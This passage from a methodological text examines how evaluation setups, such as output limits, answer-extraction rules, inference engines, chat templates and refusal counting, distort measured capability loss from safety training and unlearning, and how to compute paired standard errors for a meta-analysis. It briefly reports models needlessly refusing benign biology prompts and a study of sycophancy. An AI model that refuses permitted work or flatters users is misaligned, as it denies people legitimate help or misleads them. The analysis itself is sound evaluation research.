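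When tokens tie exactly for the highest probability, PyTorch, the library underneath transformers, picks the one with the lowest ID, whereas LMDeploy's choice depends on the timing of parallel calculations. When Pape and colleagues made LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule, the DeepSeek model's GPQA score fell by 3.5 points, although most other scores hardly changed.

### The output limit

A reply ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches the output limit, the maximum number of tokens that the harness allows. Verma varied this limit for Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K questions and kept everything else the same:

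| Output limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Replies that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.3% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

With a limit of eight tokens, the model got one question right. A limit of 256 tokens, which might look reasonable for a mathematics test, lowered accuracy by more than 40 points. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points, and the average reply grew only from 290 to 293 tokens.

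Reasoning models need a much higher token limit because their chain of thought counts towards it. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all 256 on reasoning and never reached its final answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. A safety method that changes the length of replies can therefore change a score solely because of the token limit.

### Reading the answer

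After the model replies, the harness has to find the answer in the reply. Verma generated one set of GSM8K replies with Qwen3-8B and scored them with three rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4%. Taking the number after "####", GSM8K's marker for final answers, gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a final equals sign, gave 54.6% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

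Naming the scoring rule may not be enough to make a result reproducible. Verma's two experiments on output length also used Qwen3-8B, vLLM and a "strict" scoring rule. With the same 512-token limit, they gave 92.0%, about four points more than the strict rule gave here. The book does not explain the difference.

Harnesses also differ in what they do when they can't find an answer in a model's reply. Many record a zero, but Wang and colleagues' MMLU-Pro software picks an option at random. With ten options, a model whose replies are all unreadable would score about 10%. Averaging MMLU by subject instead of by question also changes the result by several points, according to *Lessons from the Trenches*.

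The harness can avoid searching through text by comparing the probabilities of the options. If an option $a$ consists of the tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ and the prompt is $x$, its log-probability is

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens favours short answers, because each extra token adds another negative number. A one-token option with probability 0.1 scores −2.3, while a three-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.4 scores −2.7. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens raises the three-token option's score to −0.9, so the longer option scores higher. Only some harnesses make this correction.

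Comparing only the letters A to D avoids the problem of answer length, but the model has to be able to use the format. *Lessons from the Trenches* compares this method with cloze scoring, in which the prompt leaves out the list of options and the harness scores the text of each option separately. On the harder part of the science benchmark ARC, Mixtral-8x7B scored 81.3% with letters and 56.7% with cloze scoring. The older GPT-NeoX-20B did better with cloze scoring. On the easier part, it scored 26.5% with letters, close to guessing, and 72.4% with cloze scoring. The choice of method can therefore reverse a ranking.

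Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring as a compromise. The prompt lists all the options, but the harness compares the probabilities the model gives to each option's full text, corrected for length. Accuracy was usually lower than with scoring by option letter, but models were less biased towards options in particular positions.

The harness also has to look for the letter in the right place. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

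| Prompt | How the harness read the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format, no examples | From generated text | 77.2% |
| Chat format, five examples | From generated text | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five examples | Letter probabilities | 75.8% |
| Chat format | Letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1% |

The first three scores are within two points, or twenty questions, of each other. The fourth is below the 25% expected from guessing. Verma attributes this to the harness, which relied on the reply starting with the answer letter when the chat format did not ensure this. A similar comparison gave a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so a fixed correction for the scoring path would be wrong for at least some models.

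### Is prompt sensitivity caused by the scoring?

If a small change in format can make a scoring rule miss correct answers, some of the reported sensitivity to prompts may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it does. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For five of the benchmarks, they scored the replies both with standard rules and with another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and it decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

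For Gemma-2-9B on the harder part of ARC, the standard deviation of accuracy across the templates was 28 points under the standard rule, which compared option probabilities, and half a point with the judge. Using the judge also made the ranking of the four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

Some templates asked for a full sentence, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A rule that requires the letter first would fail on these in the same way as in Verma's test of Qwen3-14B. Gemma's lowest accuracy under the standard rule was 25%, the level expected from guessing.

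A model judge can make mistakes, so Hua and colleagues had three people check 600 replies from each benchmark. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's on most benchmarks, but less closely on NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories. A model judge isn't always necessary, since on MATH a rule that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. The quality of the scoring seems to matter more than whether a model or a program does it.

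This is convincing evidence that crude scoring can greatly exaggerate the effect of prompts, but it doesn't show that prompts have no effect. In the human checks, only 52% of the GPQA questions had the same result under all 12 templates, compared with 86% on ARC. The average score can stay steady while individual results change, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. The GPQA ranking of the four open models also remained unstable when the judge scored the answers, with an average correlation of 0.50.

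The remaining variation may even be consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, because a small standard deviation can still produce a noticeable gap between the best and worst prompts. With the judge, the standard deviation for the open models on ARC was between 0.5 and 1.1 points. If scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best and worst of 24 prompts will differ by about four points on average. Wang and colleagues found differences of four to five points on MMLU, though this comparison is only rough because the benchmarks and models are different.

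This explanation does not cover several of the other findings. Hua and colleagues changed prompt wording and option labels but not option order, so they did not test the preference for certain positions that Alzahrani and colleagues found. They also varied the solved examples on MATH, and scores remained stable, which suggests that the 34-point effect of example order in Verma's test is unusual or partly due to scoring. A better judge also cannot recover an answer that the output limit cut off or undo an engine's repetition penalty.

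### Faults, choices and noise

A setup has a fault if it marks correct answers as wrong or does something other than what the researchers intended. Researchers can fix a fault without changing what the test is meant to measure. Other differences between setups come from legitimate choices that make it a different test. For example, a model can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. On MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 53.5% with immediate answers and 72.6% with reasoning. On MMLU, reasoning lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 66.6% to 62.7%. Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

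| What varied | Model and benchmark | Lowest and highest score | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.1%, 93.2% | Fault if many replies reach the limit | Verma |
| Position of the scored letter | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 21.1%, 77.2% | Fault | Verma |
| Extraction rule | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 54.6%, 90.4% | Mostly fault | Verma |
| Inference engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 61.9%, 78.5% | Mostly fault | Pape and colleagues |
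| Immediate answer or reasoning | GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 53.5%, 72.6% | Choice | Wang and colleagues |
| Cloze or letter scoring | Mixtral-8x7B, ARC | 56.7%, 81.3% | Choice | *Lessons from the Trenches* |
| Order of examples | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 35.8%, 69.8% | Unclear | Verma |
| Attention program | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 90.2%, 92.6% | Noise | Verma |

Whether a setting is a mistake depends on what the study is meant to measure. A low output limit is a mistake in a test of mathematical ability, but it makes sense if the researchers want to know what a model can do on a small budget. A strict extraction rule is appropriate when the model's answers will go to software that accepts only one format. But a lower score under that rule can reflect worse formatting rather than less knowledge.

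Rounding differences are closer to noise, because they have no consistent direction and no engine's result is the correct one. Pape and colleagues consider it impractical to remove them completely, since they come from the optimisations that make the engines fast. Researchers can measure their size by running the same test on two engines after correcting the default settings.

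## When the evaluation setup changes the measured loss

Researchers who study a safety intervention usually test the original model and the changed one in the same setup. Subtracting one score from the other removes the setup's effect if that effect is the same for both models, as when a poor prompt lowers both scores by ten points. But an intervention can also change how a model responds to the setup, and then part of the setup's effect stays in the measured loss.

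### What cancels and what remains

Leaving chance error aside, write the score of model $m$ in setup $s$ as

$$\text{score}(m,s) = \mu + \alpha(m) + \beta(s) + \gamma(m,s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all models and setups studied, $\alpha(m)$ is how far model $m$'s average is from $\mu$, and $\beta(s)$ is how much setup $s$ raises or lowers scores on average. The interaction, $\gamma(m,s)$, is any effect of setup $s$ on model $m$ beyond that average effect.

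Let $m_0$ be the model before the intervention and $m_1$ the model after it. If researchers test both in setup $s$, they measure

$$d = \alpha(m_1) - \alpha(m_0) + \gamma(m_1,s) - \gamma(m_0,s)$$

The general effect $\beta(s)$ cancels, but the difference between the interactions remains. Now suppose they copy the original model's score from another paper, which used setup $s'$:

$$d = \alpha(m_1) - \alpha(m_0) + \beta(s) - \beta(s') + \gamma(m_1,s) - \gamma(m_0,s')$$

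In this case $\beta$ does not cancel either.

To illustrate the size of the problem with invented numbers, let $\mu$ be 60, let $\alpha$ be +1 before the intervention and −1 after it, and let $\beta$ be +4 in setup A and −4 in setup B. The last number in each sum is the interaction.

| Invented scores | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 + 1 + 4 − 1 = 64 | 60 + 1 − 4 + 1 = 58 |
| After | 60 − 1 + 4 + 1 = 64 | 60 − 1 − 4 − 1 = 54 |
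| $d$ | 0 | −4 |

The average loss is two points, but a team that used setup A would find no loss and a team that used setup B would find a loss of four, even though each team correctly used the same setup for both models. The error is larger when a team copies its baseline from the other setup. Testing the changed model in B against a baseline from A gives $54 - 64 = -10$, and testing it in A against a baseline from B gives $64 - 58 = +6$, an apparent improvement.

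Running both models in both setups reveals the interaction but takes four test runs instead of two. Subtracting one $d$ from the other removes $\mu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the four-point difference here comes entirely from $\gamma$.

The model is limited near the ends of the scale, where scores can't go much lower or higher. With an output limit of eight tokens, Verma's model scored almost zero on GSM8K, and a safety-trained version of it would presumably do the same. The measured loss would then be close to zero, however much damage the safety training had done.

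### How large interactions can be

Pape and colleagues' comparison of inference engines shows that the choice of engine can greatly change the gap between two models. On GSM8K with the transformers library, Qwen3 4B scored 90.8% and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5%, a 12.4-point lead for Qwen3. With Ollama, Qwen3 again scored 90.8%, but the DeepSeek model scored 61.9%, which widened the lead to 28.9 points. The lead grew because Ollama's default settings lowered only the DeepSeek model's score.

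These are two different models, not one model before and after a safety intervention. A safety-trained model normally shares its prompt format and most of its habits with the original, so its interactions with the evaluation setup are probably smaller, though not necessarily negligible. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning that taught them to reason in Greek. A repetition penalty lowered one original model's score by 0.4 points and the fine-tuned version's by 9.7, so turning on that one setting would make the fine-tuning look 9.3 points worse. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the penalty removed steps the fine-tuned model needed, because it repeated itself as part of its reasoning.

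The same change of setup can help one model and harm another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One setup used a program that split each question into parts and sent them to separate model calls. Compared with asking the same questions directly, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Sycophancy is not a capability, but the same arithmetic applies to capability benchmarks.

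### Copied baselines

Researchers sometimes have to copy baseline scores from other reports. *Lessons from the Trenches* notes that the developers of the first Llama model took scores for PaLM and Chinchilla from those models' technical reports because neither model was public.

A dispute about reinforcement learning shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. In most of them, the original model's score was well below its official score or its score in a standardised evaluation. They suggest possible causes including answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature and output limits. In one of the papers, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points from about 49%, but a separate evaluation had given the original model 64.3%.

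A commenter on the LessWrong version of Chandak and colleagues' *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* pointed out two possible explanations for this gap. The better setup might add 15 points to the model's score both before and after training, which would be a difference in $\beta$ and leave the gain at 21.4 points. Or it might raise only the original model's score, which would be an interaction and reduce the gain to about six points. Chandak and colleagues replied that, as far as they knew, the trained models from those papers had not been released, so they could not run the original and trained models in the same setup. Their comparison therefore also depends on copied baselines.

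A baseline score that is too low would hide a capability loss. If the original model often answers in an unreadable format, and safety training happens to make its answers more readable, that improvement can offset a real decline in mathematical ability.

Even a single paper can use unequal setups. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), researchers often give a trained model many attempts at each problem but the original model only one or a few. Some of the reported gains shrink or disappear when both models get the same number of attempts.

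### Changed answer formats

Fine-tuning can tie a model's answers to the prompt format used in training. In an example from outside safety, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (*Augur*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B for a system that reads about a planned product or policy change and chooses one of five actions, such as "ship" or "delay". The fine-tuned model got 8 of 11 test cases right with the system's usual prompt but none with a generic instruction, partly because it named actions that were not on the list.

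The test compared three models, including the original Qwen3-32B. The fine-tuned model did best with the usual prompt and worst with the generic one, so a before-and-after comparison would show a gain with one prompt and a loss with the other. Eleven cases are too few to estimate how large the effect usually is, but the fall from eight to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. Safety training on a thousand short refusals, like that of Huang and colleagues, might also make a model depend on a narrow format, though this example cannot establish that.

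Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing the prompt could turn a measured loss into a gain. All twelve of their fine-tuned versions did worse than the original model on common-sense questions, with a headline deficit of 3.0 points. When they asked the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. A letter-only prompt isn't always better, though, because on logic questions it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

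Scoring only a model's answer letter can also hide serious damage. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making Qwen2.5-14B forget hazardous knowledge. NPO trains the model away from its original responses to the unwanted text, and RMU disrupts its activations on that text. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, the NPO model scored 72% and the RMU model 76%. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, the NPO model scored 0% and the RMU model 90%. An NPO-trained Llama model answered an open question by repeating a meaningless string. Such a model can still pass a multiple-choice test if it gives the correct letter the highest score of the four.

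GSM8K and MMLU also test different abilities, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring method. Scoring the same questions from both letter probabilities and generated text would isolate it. For generated answers, researchers should also report how many of each model's replies the scoring rule could not parse.

### Longer or shorter reasoning

An intervention that lengthens a model's reasoning causes more replies to reach the output limit, which can lower accuracy sharply, as Verma's runs showed. Even a generous limit can affect some models more than others. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports results for eight models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of each model's replies reached the limit. On the harder AIME problems, 7% to 11% of the reasoning models' replies reached it, compared with 0.3% to 7%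 for the other models.

DirectRefusal probably teaches shorter reasoning, which creates the opposite bias. With a low token limit, the original model would run out of tokens more often than the safety-trained one, and the loss would look smaller than it is. Xie and colleagues used a limit of 5,000 tokens, which is low enough for a reasoning model that this bias is worth checking for.

The simplest check is to report the share of each model's replies that reach the limit, and raise the limit until neither share is large enough to affect the results. Researchers could also compare the models at equal lengths of reasoning. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a form of safety training that would make this easier. Each training prompt specifies how many tokens the model should think for, up to 4,000, and the reward depends on both safety and keeping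 to that length.

### Refusals of harmless questions

Whether a needless refusal lowers a benchmark score depends on how the test asks for an answer. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, asked two models questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with and without the answer options. In multiple-choice form, the models almost never refused even the questions they usually refused in open form, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest. The instruction to reply with a letter was the main reason they didn't refuse. WMDP questions are not harmless, but the same instruction would probably also suppress needless refusals of harmless questions.

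Refusal rates also vary with the wording of the prompt. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused benign biology prompts 42% of the time in their original wording and 62% of the time with another framing, although there were only twelve of these prompts. Rewording prompts could therefore change the measured capability loss from safety training, even if it makes no difference to a model without that training.

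Evaluators of commercial systems also have to decide how to score a task when a filter intervenes. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, uses the same base model as Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* explains. The safeguards send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions, and counted the older model's answers, so its score reflects both models. Another evaluator, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted refusals against Fable 5. The measured loss from the safeguards was larger under the second rule.

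Researchers can expose this effect by counting refusals separately from wrong answers for both models. They should also check the count. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 replies that a model judge had labelled as refusals and found that 136 contained a real answer. Gringras found that detecting refusals by keyword would have changed the conclusion for four of five findings.

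### Chat templates and system prompts

Safety training mostly uses conversations in a chat format, so its effects may be weaker when a harness sends plain text. If the intervention is a system prompt and the harness omits it, scores will not change. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that one version of a system prompt for more supportive refusals left the MMLU score about the same but lowered the HellaSwag score by five points.

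After unlearning, the measured loss can depend on other text in the prompt, so testing only on ordinary questions can hide differences between methods. *RA$^2$* (2026) compares a new unlearning method with RMU by measuring how closely each model's answers overlap with those of the original model. On ordinary MMLU questions, the overlap was almost the same, at 49.0% and 49.2%. When text from WMDP came before the question, the overlap was 43.7% for the new method and 28.0% for RMU.

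A chat template can also change the test without anyone noticing. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos omitted a flag, the template turned off their model's reasoning, and the share of replies without the requested answer line appeared to fall from 24% to 1.1%. They caught the mistake because they had rerun a model whose result they already knew. Saving the exact text sent to each model, or testing both models with and without the template, would make such errors easier to find.

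### Is following a format a capability?

It is debatable whether a safety-trained model has lost a capability if it solves a problem but writes the answer in the wrong format. It has lost one for a developer whose software has to read the answer. IFEval treats following format instructions as a separate ability. On this view, researchers should request the same format from the safety-trained model and the model it is compared with, and mark unreadable answers as wrong.

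The opposite view is that the mathematical ability is intact and the formatting is easy to repair. Kirouane and Petrocheilos reduced missing answer lines from 24% to 2.5% with further reinforcement learning. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) reports that when developers add vision to a language model, the loss on text tasks depends mainly on how strict the task is about output format. On this view, it is better to score replies with a tolerant rule or a model judge, which researchers have checked on replies from both models.

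It can be hard to tell whether an ability is lost or only suppressed. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a reasoning model that lost accuracy after further training, partly because it no longer reasoned before answering. Forcing it to continue reasoning recovered less than half of the loss, and under a criterion fixed in advance, this result counted as lost ability. But retraining for twenty updates then closed almost the whole gap, and the researchers withdrew the claim that the model had lost more than the habit of reasoning.

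Reporting a strict and a tolerant score together shows how much of a loss comes from format. In Khedar and colleagues' main test of 50 cases, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 54% to 50% when unreadable answers counted as wrong. Among the 44 answers that the program could read, accuracy was 57%, a small gain over the original 54%. The 57% may be too high, because a model might fail to follow the format mainly on the cases it finds hardest. A person or a judge would settle this by reading the other six answers.

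The strict score is needed to show that developers can adopt a safety method without disrupting their software, and the tolerant score is needed to show that the model has kept its knowledge.

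## Extracting comparable effects and standard errors from papers

A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, could estimate the average capability loss from safety interventions and how much of the variation between papers is associated with the evaluation setup. No one appears to have published one on exactly this question, but the methods are available from general statistics and related AI research. The first step is to turn each paper's results into rows of data. Each row needs the capability change $d$, its standard error (SE, the typical size of the chance error in $d$), and a record of how the researchers ran the test.

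### Which comparisons to include

Each row should compare the changed model with the same model just before the intervention, but many tables don't allow this. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) compares two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and other abilities. One version went through SimNPO, an existing unlearning method, and the other went through SimNPO plus the paper's own addition, which pushes the model's representations of unwanted material away from its other representations. On HumanEval, the SimNPO model solved 74 of the 164 problems and the model with the addition solved 68.

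The 3.7-point loss measures only the effect of Tang and Khanna's addition, because both models had already been through unlearning. The table has no row for the original model, so it doesn't show how much unlearning as a whole lowered the score, which could be much more than 3.7 points or nothing. The comparison is enough to test whether the addition does further damage, which was Tang and Khanna's question. Measuring the full effect of unlearning would require running the original model in the same setup.

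The model "just before the intervention" has to be defined for each method. In the TOFU test, the right baseline is the model after it has learned the invented facts and before it unlearns any of them. Tang and Khanna also use a model that never saw the unwanted facts, but it is a target for successful forgetting, not a baseline for capability loss. When the intervention is filtering the training data, the baseline is the matching model trained on the unfiltered text.

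Both scores should also come from the same questions and the same setup, and a row with a copied baseline should at least be flagged. Some tests are too faulty to include. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, studied whether cheaper ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. They left MATH out of their tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because a parsing mismatch gave even the original model a score close to zero.

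Papers often report several versions of a method, with different strengths or stopping points. Whoever extracts the data should choose one by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the version that the researchers recommend, because picking the one with the smallest capability loss would bias the result. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, counts a preprint and its later conference version as one study. It also records a defence's loss of usefulness together with its effect on safety. This helps because a small capability loss may only mean that the intervention was weak.

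### Choosing a scale for the loss

The unlearning method RSNPO lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's MMLU score from 67.0% to 55.3% in Yin and colleagues' tests. There are at least four ways to express this loss. The table applies them to this result and to two invented results with the same 11.7-point loss. All three assume a test where guessing scores 25%.

| Result | Before → after | Change in points | Share of score kept | Share of above-chance score kept | Log odds ratio |
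|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNPO | 67.0 → 55.3 | −11.7 | 83% | 72% | −0.50 |
| Invented, low start | 37.0 → 25.3 | −11.7 | 68% | 2.5% | −0.55 |
| Invented, high start | 97.0 → 85.3 | −11.7 | 88% | 84% | −1.72 |

If $p_0$ is the accuracy before the intervention and $p_1$ the accuracy after it, the log odds ratio is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Percentage points are the easiest to understand, but they don't show the difference between the rows. The model that started with a low score has lost almost all of its ability beyond guessing, and only the share of the above-chance score makes this obvious. The model that started with a high score now makes almost five times as many errors, so it has by far the largest log odds ratio.

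The more informative scales work poorly when scores are near chance, 0% or 100%. When a model starts only 12 points above chance, a random error of one point moves the above-chance share by about eight points. The share is negative when a model scores below chance, as the unlearned model that scored 23.5% on MMLU did. The log odds ratio is infinite when a score is 0% or 100%, and one of the unlearned models in Fan and colleagues' study scored 0% on GSM8K.

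The size of a loss in percentage points also depends on which questions a benchmark includes. Kübler and colleagues show that dropping the questions on which two models agree makes the loss larger without strengthening the evidence for it. A one-point loss on a benchmark with many very easy questions may therefore reflect more damage than a one-point loss on a benchmark with fewer.

It is safest to extract the raw scores and the number of questions, because all four scales can be computed from them. Percentage points work well for the main analysis because their standard error is simple, and the log odds ratio is a useful check on whether the conclusions depend on the scale. For small changes at accuracy $p$, the standard error of the log odds ratio is roughly the standard error of $d$ (as a proportion) divided by $p(1-p)$.

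Each benchmark should have its own row, even if the paper gives only an average in its main text. Wang (2025) warns in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a plain average of MMLU and HumanEval is likely to be less informative than MMLU alone, because HumanEval has so few problems.

### The standard error of a before-and-after difference

The two models in a comparison usually answer the same questions, and most of the time they are both right or both wrong. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect $d$. The table below uses invented counts to sort MMLU's 14,042 questions for a model whose accuracy fell from 60% to 59%.

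| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 7,372 | 1,053 |
| **Wrong before** | 913 | 4,704 |

The flip rate $f$ is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models got right. Here it is $(1{,}053 + 913)/14{,}042$, or 14%. To derive the standard error, give each question a value $D$. It is −1 if only the original model was right, +1 if only the changed model was right, and 0 otherwise. The average of $D$ is $d$, written as a proportion. Since $D^2$ is 1 for every flipped question and 0 for the rest, the average of $D^2$ is $f$. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the variance of $D$ is $f - d^2$. Averaging over $N$ questions divides the variance by $N$:

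$$\text{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{f - d^2}{N}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

The approximation holds when $d$ is small. In the example it gives $\sqrt{0.14/14{,}042}$, or 0.32 points.

A common mistake is to treat the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of questions. The variances of the two accuracies then add up, and at 60% accuracy the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{14{,}042}} = 0.58 \text{ points}$$

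The one-point loss is 3.2 standard errors from zero with the first formula and 1.7 with the second. The mistake is easy to make because lm-eval prints a standard error beside each score, and the usual way of combining two of them assumes the scores are independent.

Tang and Khanna seem to have used the formula for independent scores. They conclude that their addition preserved capability, partly because every difference was within 1.2 standard errors. For HumanEval, they report a difference of 0.67 standard errors, which matches that formula. The difference would have been about 1.3 standard errors if the two models had differed on 14% of the problems, and 2.1 if they had differed on 5%. We can't tell which of the three figures is closest to the correct one without the results for individual problems.

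Both formulas treat the benchmark as a random sample of independent questions. If several questions share a passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, and the true standard error is larger than the formulas give. For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by $\sqrt{N}$.

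### McNemar's test

Counting flips also gives a simple test of whether accuracy changed at all. If the intervention made no difference to accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the original model got right and $c$ the number that only the changed model got right. The statistician McNemar proposed this statistic in 1947:

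$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

In the MMLU example it is $140^2/1{,}966$, or about 10. A value that large would occur by chance about once in 600 times if the two models were equally accurate.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version of the test. They calculate the probability that at least $b$ of the $b + c$ flips would be losses if each flip were equally likely to be a loss or a gain. They apply it mainly to quantised models, which store some of their numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. One form of quantisation lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 0.79 points across 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so this is strong evidence of a loss. The formula for independent scores would give a standard error of about 0.44 points and leave the result in doubt. A one-sided test suits their purpose, but a two-sided test is usually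 better for safety interventions because some of them raise scores.

A high flip rate does not by itself mean that a model is worse. Running the same 8B model a second time flipped 1.3% of the answers, and running it with different software or hardware flipped up to 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy. One form of quantisation flipped 8.7% of the answers and left the overall score almost unchanged. Another flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy, because more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

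The test shows whether there is evidence of a change, but a meta-analysis also needs the size of the change, so the row should contain $d$ and its standard error instead of a p-value. Wang recommends combining several benchmarks using z-scores, which divide $d$ by its standard error. Z-scores work for deciding which of two models is better, but they depend on the number of items in the benchmark as well as the size of the loss. With a flip rate of 14%, a one-point loss has a z-score of 3.2 on MMLU and 0.3 on HumanEval. A non-significant result also doesn't establish that capability is intact, which requires an equivalence test.

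### When a paper gives only two accuracies

Most papers do not report a flip rate. If the researchers have released per-item outputs (each model's answer to every question), a reader can count the flips. If they have released both models, a reader can rerun them, although the new setup may not match the original. Otherwise, the reader has to assume a flip rate.

The two accuracies limit the possible flip rate. It can't be smaller than the accuracy loss, because a loss of one point requires at least 1% of the answers to change. In the example of 60% and 59%, it also can't exceed 81%. Treating the scores as independent assumes a flip rate of 48%, which would mean the changed model is just as likely to answer a question correctly whether the original model got it right or wrong. This is implausible for two versions of one model.

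Published flip rates narrow the range:

- **Repeated runs of the same model:** 1.3% in Kübler and colleagues' tests. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports 5.4% for two runs of a group of models, with large differences between models.
- **Quantised models:** about 3% to 13% for most of the models that Kübler and colleagues tested across all their benchmarks, but 15% to 21% for two versions of the 8B model on MMLU-Pro, where answers are longer.
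- **A pruned model,** from which developers had removed half of the weights in a regular pattern and which they had then retrained: 21%.
- **Different models of similar accuracy:** Wang found that the variance of the difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, which corresponds to a flip rate of 24% at 60% accuracy.

None of these is a safety intervention. Fine-tuning on refusals probably changes a model more than light quantisation does, but a model should still agree with its earlier self more often than with an unrelated model. A range of 5% to 24%, with a middle value of 14%, is therefore reasonable for small losses. Wang notes an exception for models that score close to chance on multiple-choice tests, where the error is nearer to the independent value because many answers are guesses.

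| Standard error in points | $f$ = 5% | $f$ = 14% | $f$ = 24% | Independent, at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (14,042 questions) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 0.62 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.91 |
| GPQA (198) | 1.59 | 2.66 | 3.48 | 4.92 |
| HumanEval (164) | 1.75 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 5.41 |

Large accuracy losses call for a higher assumed flip rate. RSNPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 11.7 points, so at least 11.7% of the answers must have flipped, and a rate of 5% is impossible. The flip rate equals the size of the net change plus twice the share of questions that flipped in the less common direction. The net change is known, so an analyst only has to assume a value for that share.

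Analysts should then run the whole analysis three times, with a low, a middle and a high flip rate. If the conclusion is the same each time, the missing information doesn't matter much. If it changes, they should say so in their report and request per-item outputs, starting with the papers that most influence the result.

### Errors that are too large or too small

The wrong standard error affects more than the individual rows. Heterogeneity is the variation between studies' true effects, and a simple estimate of it subtracts the expected chance variance from the variance of the observed effects. Suppose several papers test one method on MMLU, and their values of $d$ have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With a standard error of 0.32, the remaining standard deviation is

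$$\sqrt{0.6^2 - 0.32^2} = 0.51 \text{ points}$$

With the independent value of 0.58, it is 0.15. In the second analysis, nearly all the disagreement between papers would seem due to chance, so nobody would look for an effect of the evaluation setup.

Leaving out sources of chance causes the opposite error. The paired formula accounts for the choice of questions, and also for randomness in decoding if the flip rate comes from the run being analyzed, because the randomness in one answer doesn't affect the others. But if a paper sampled its answers at a high temperature and the analyst assumes a flip rate from deterministic runs, the standard error will be too small.

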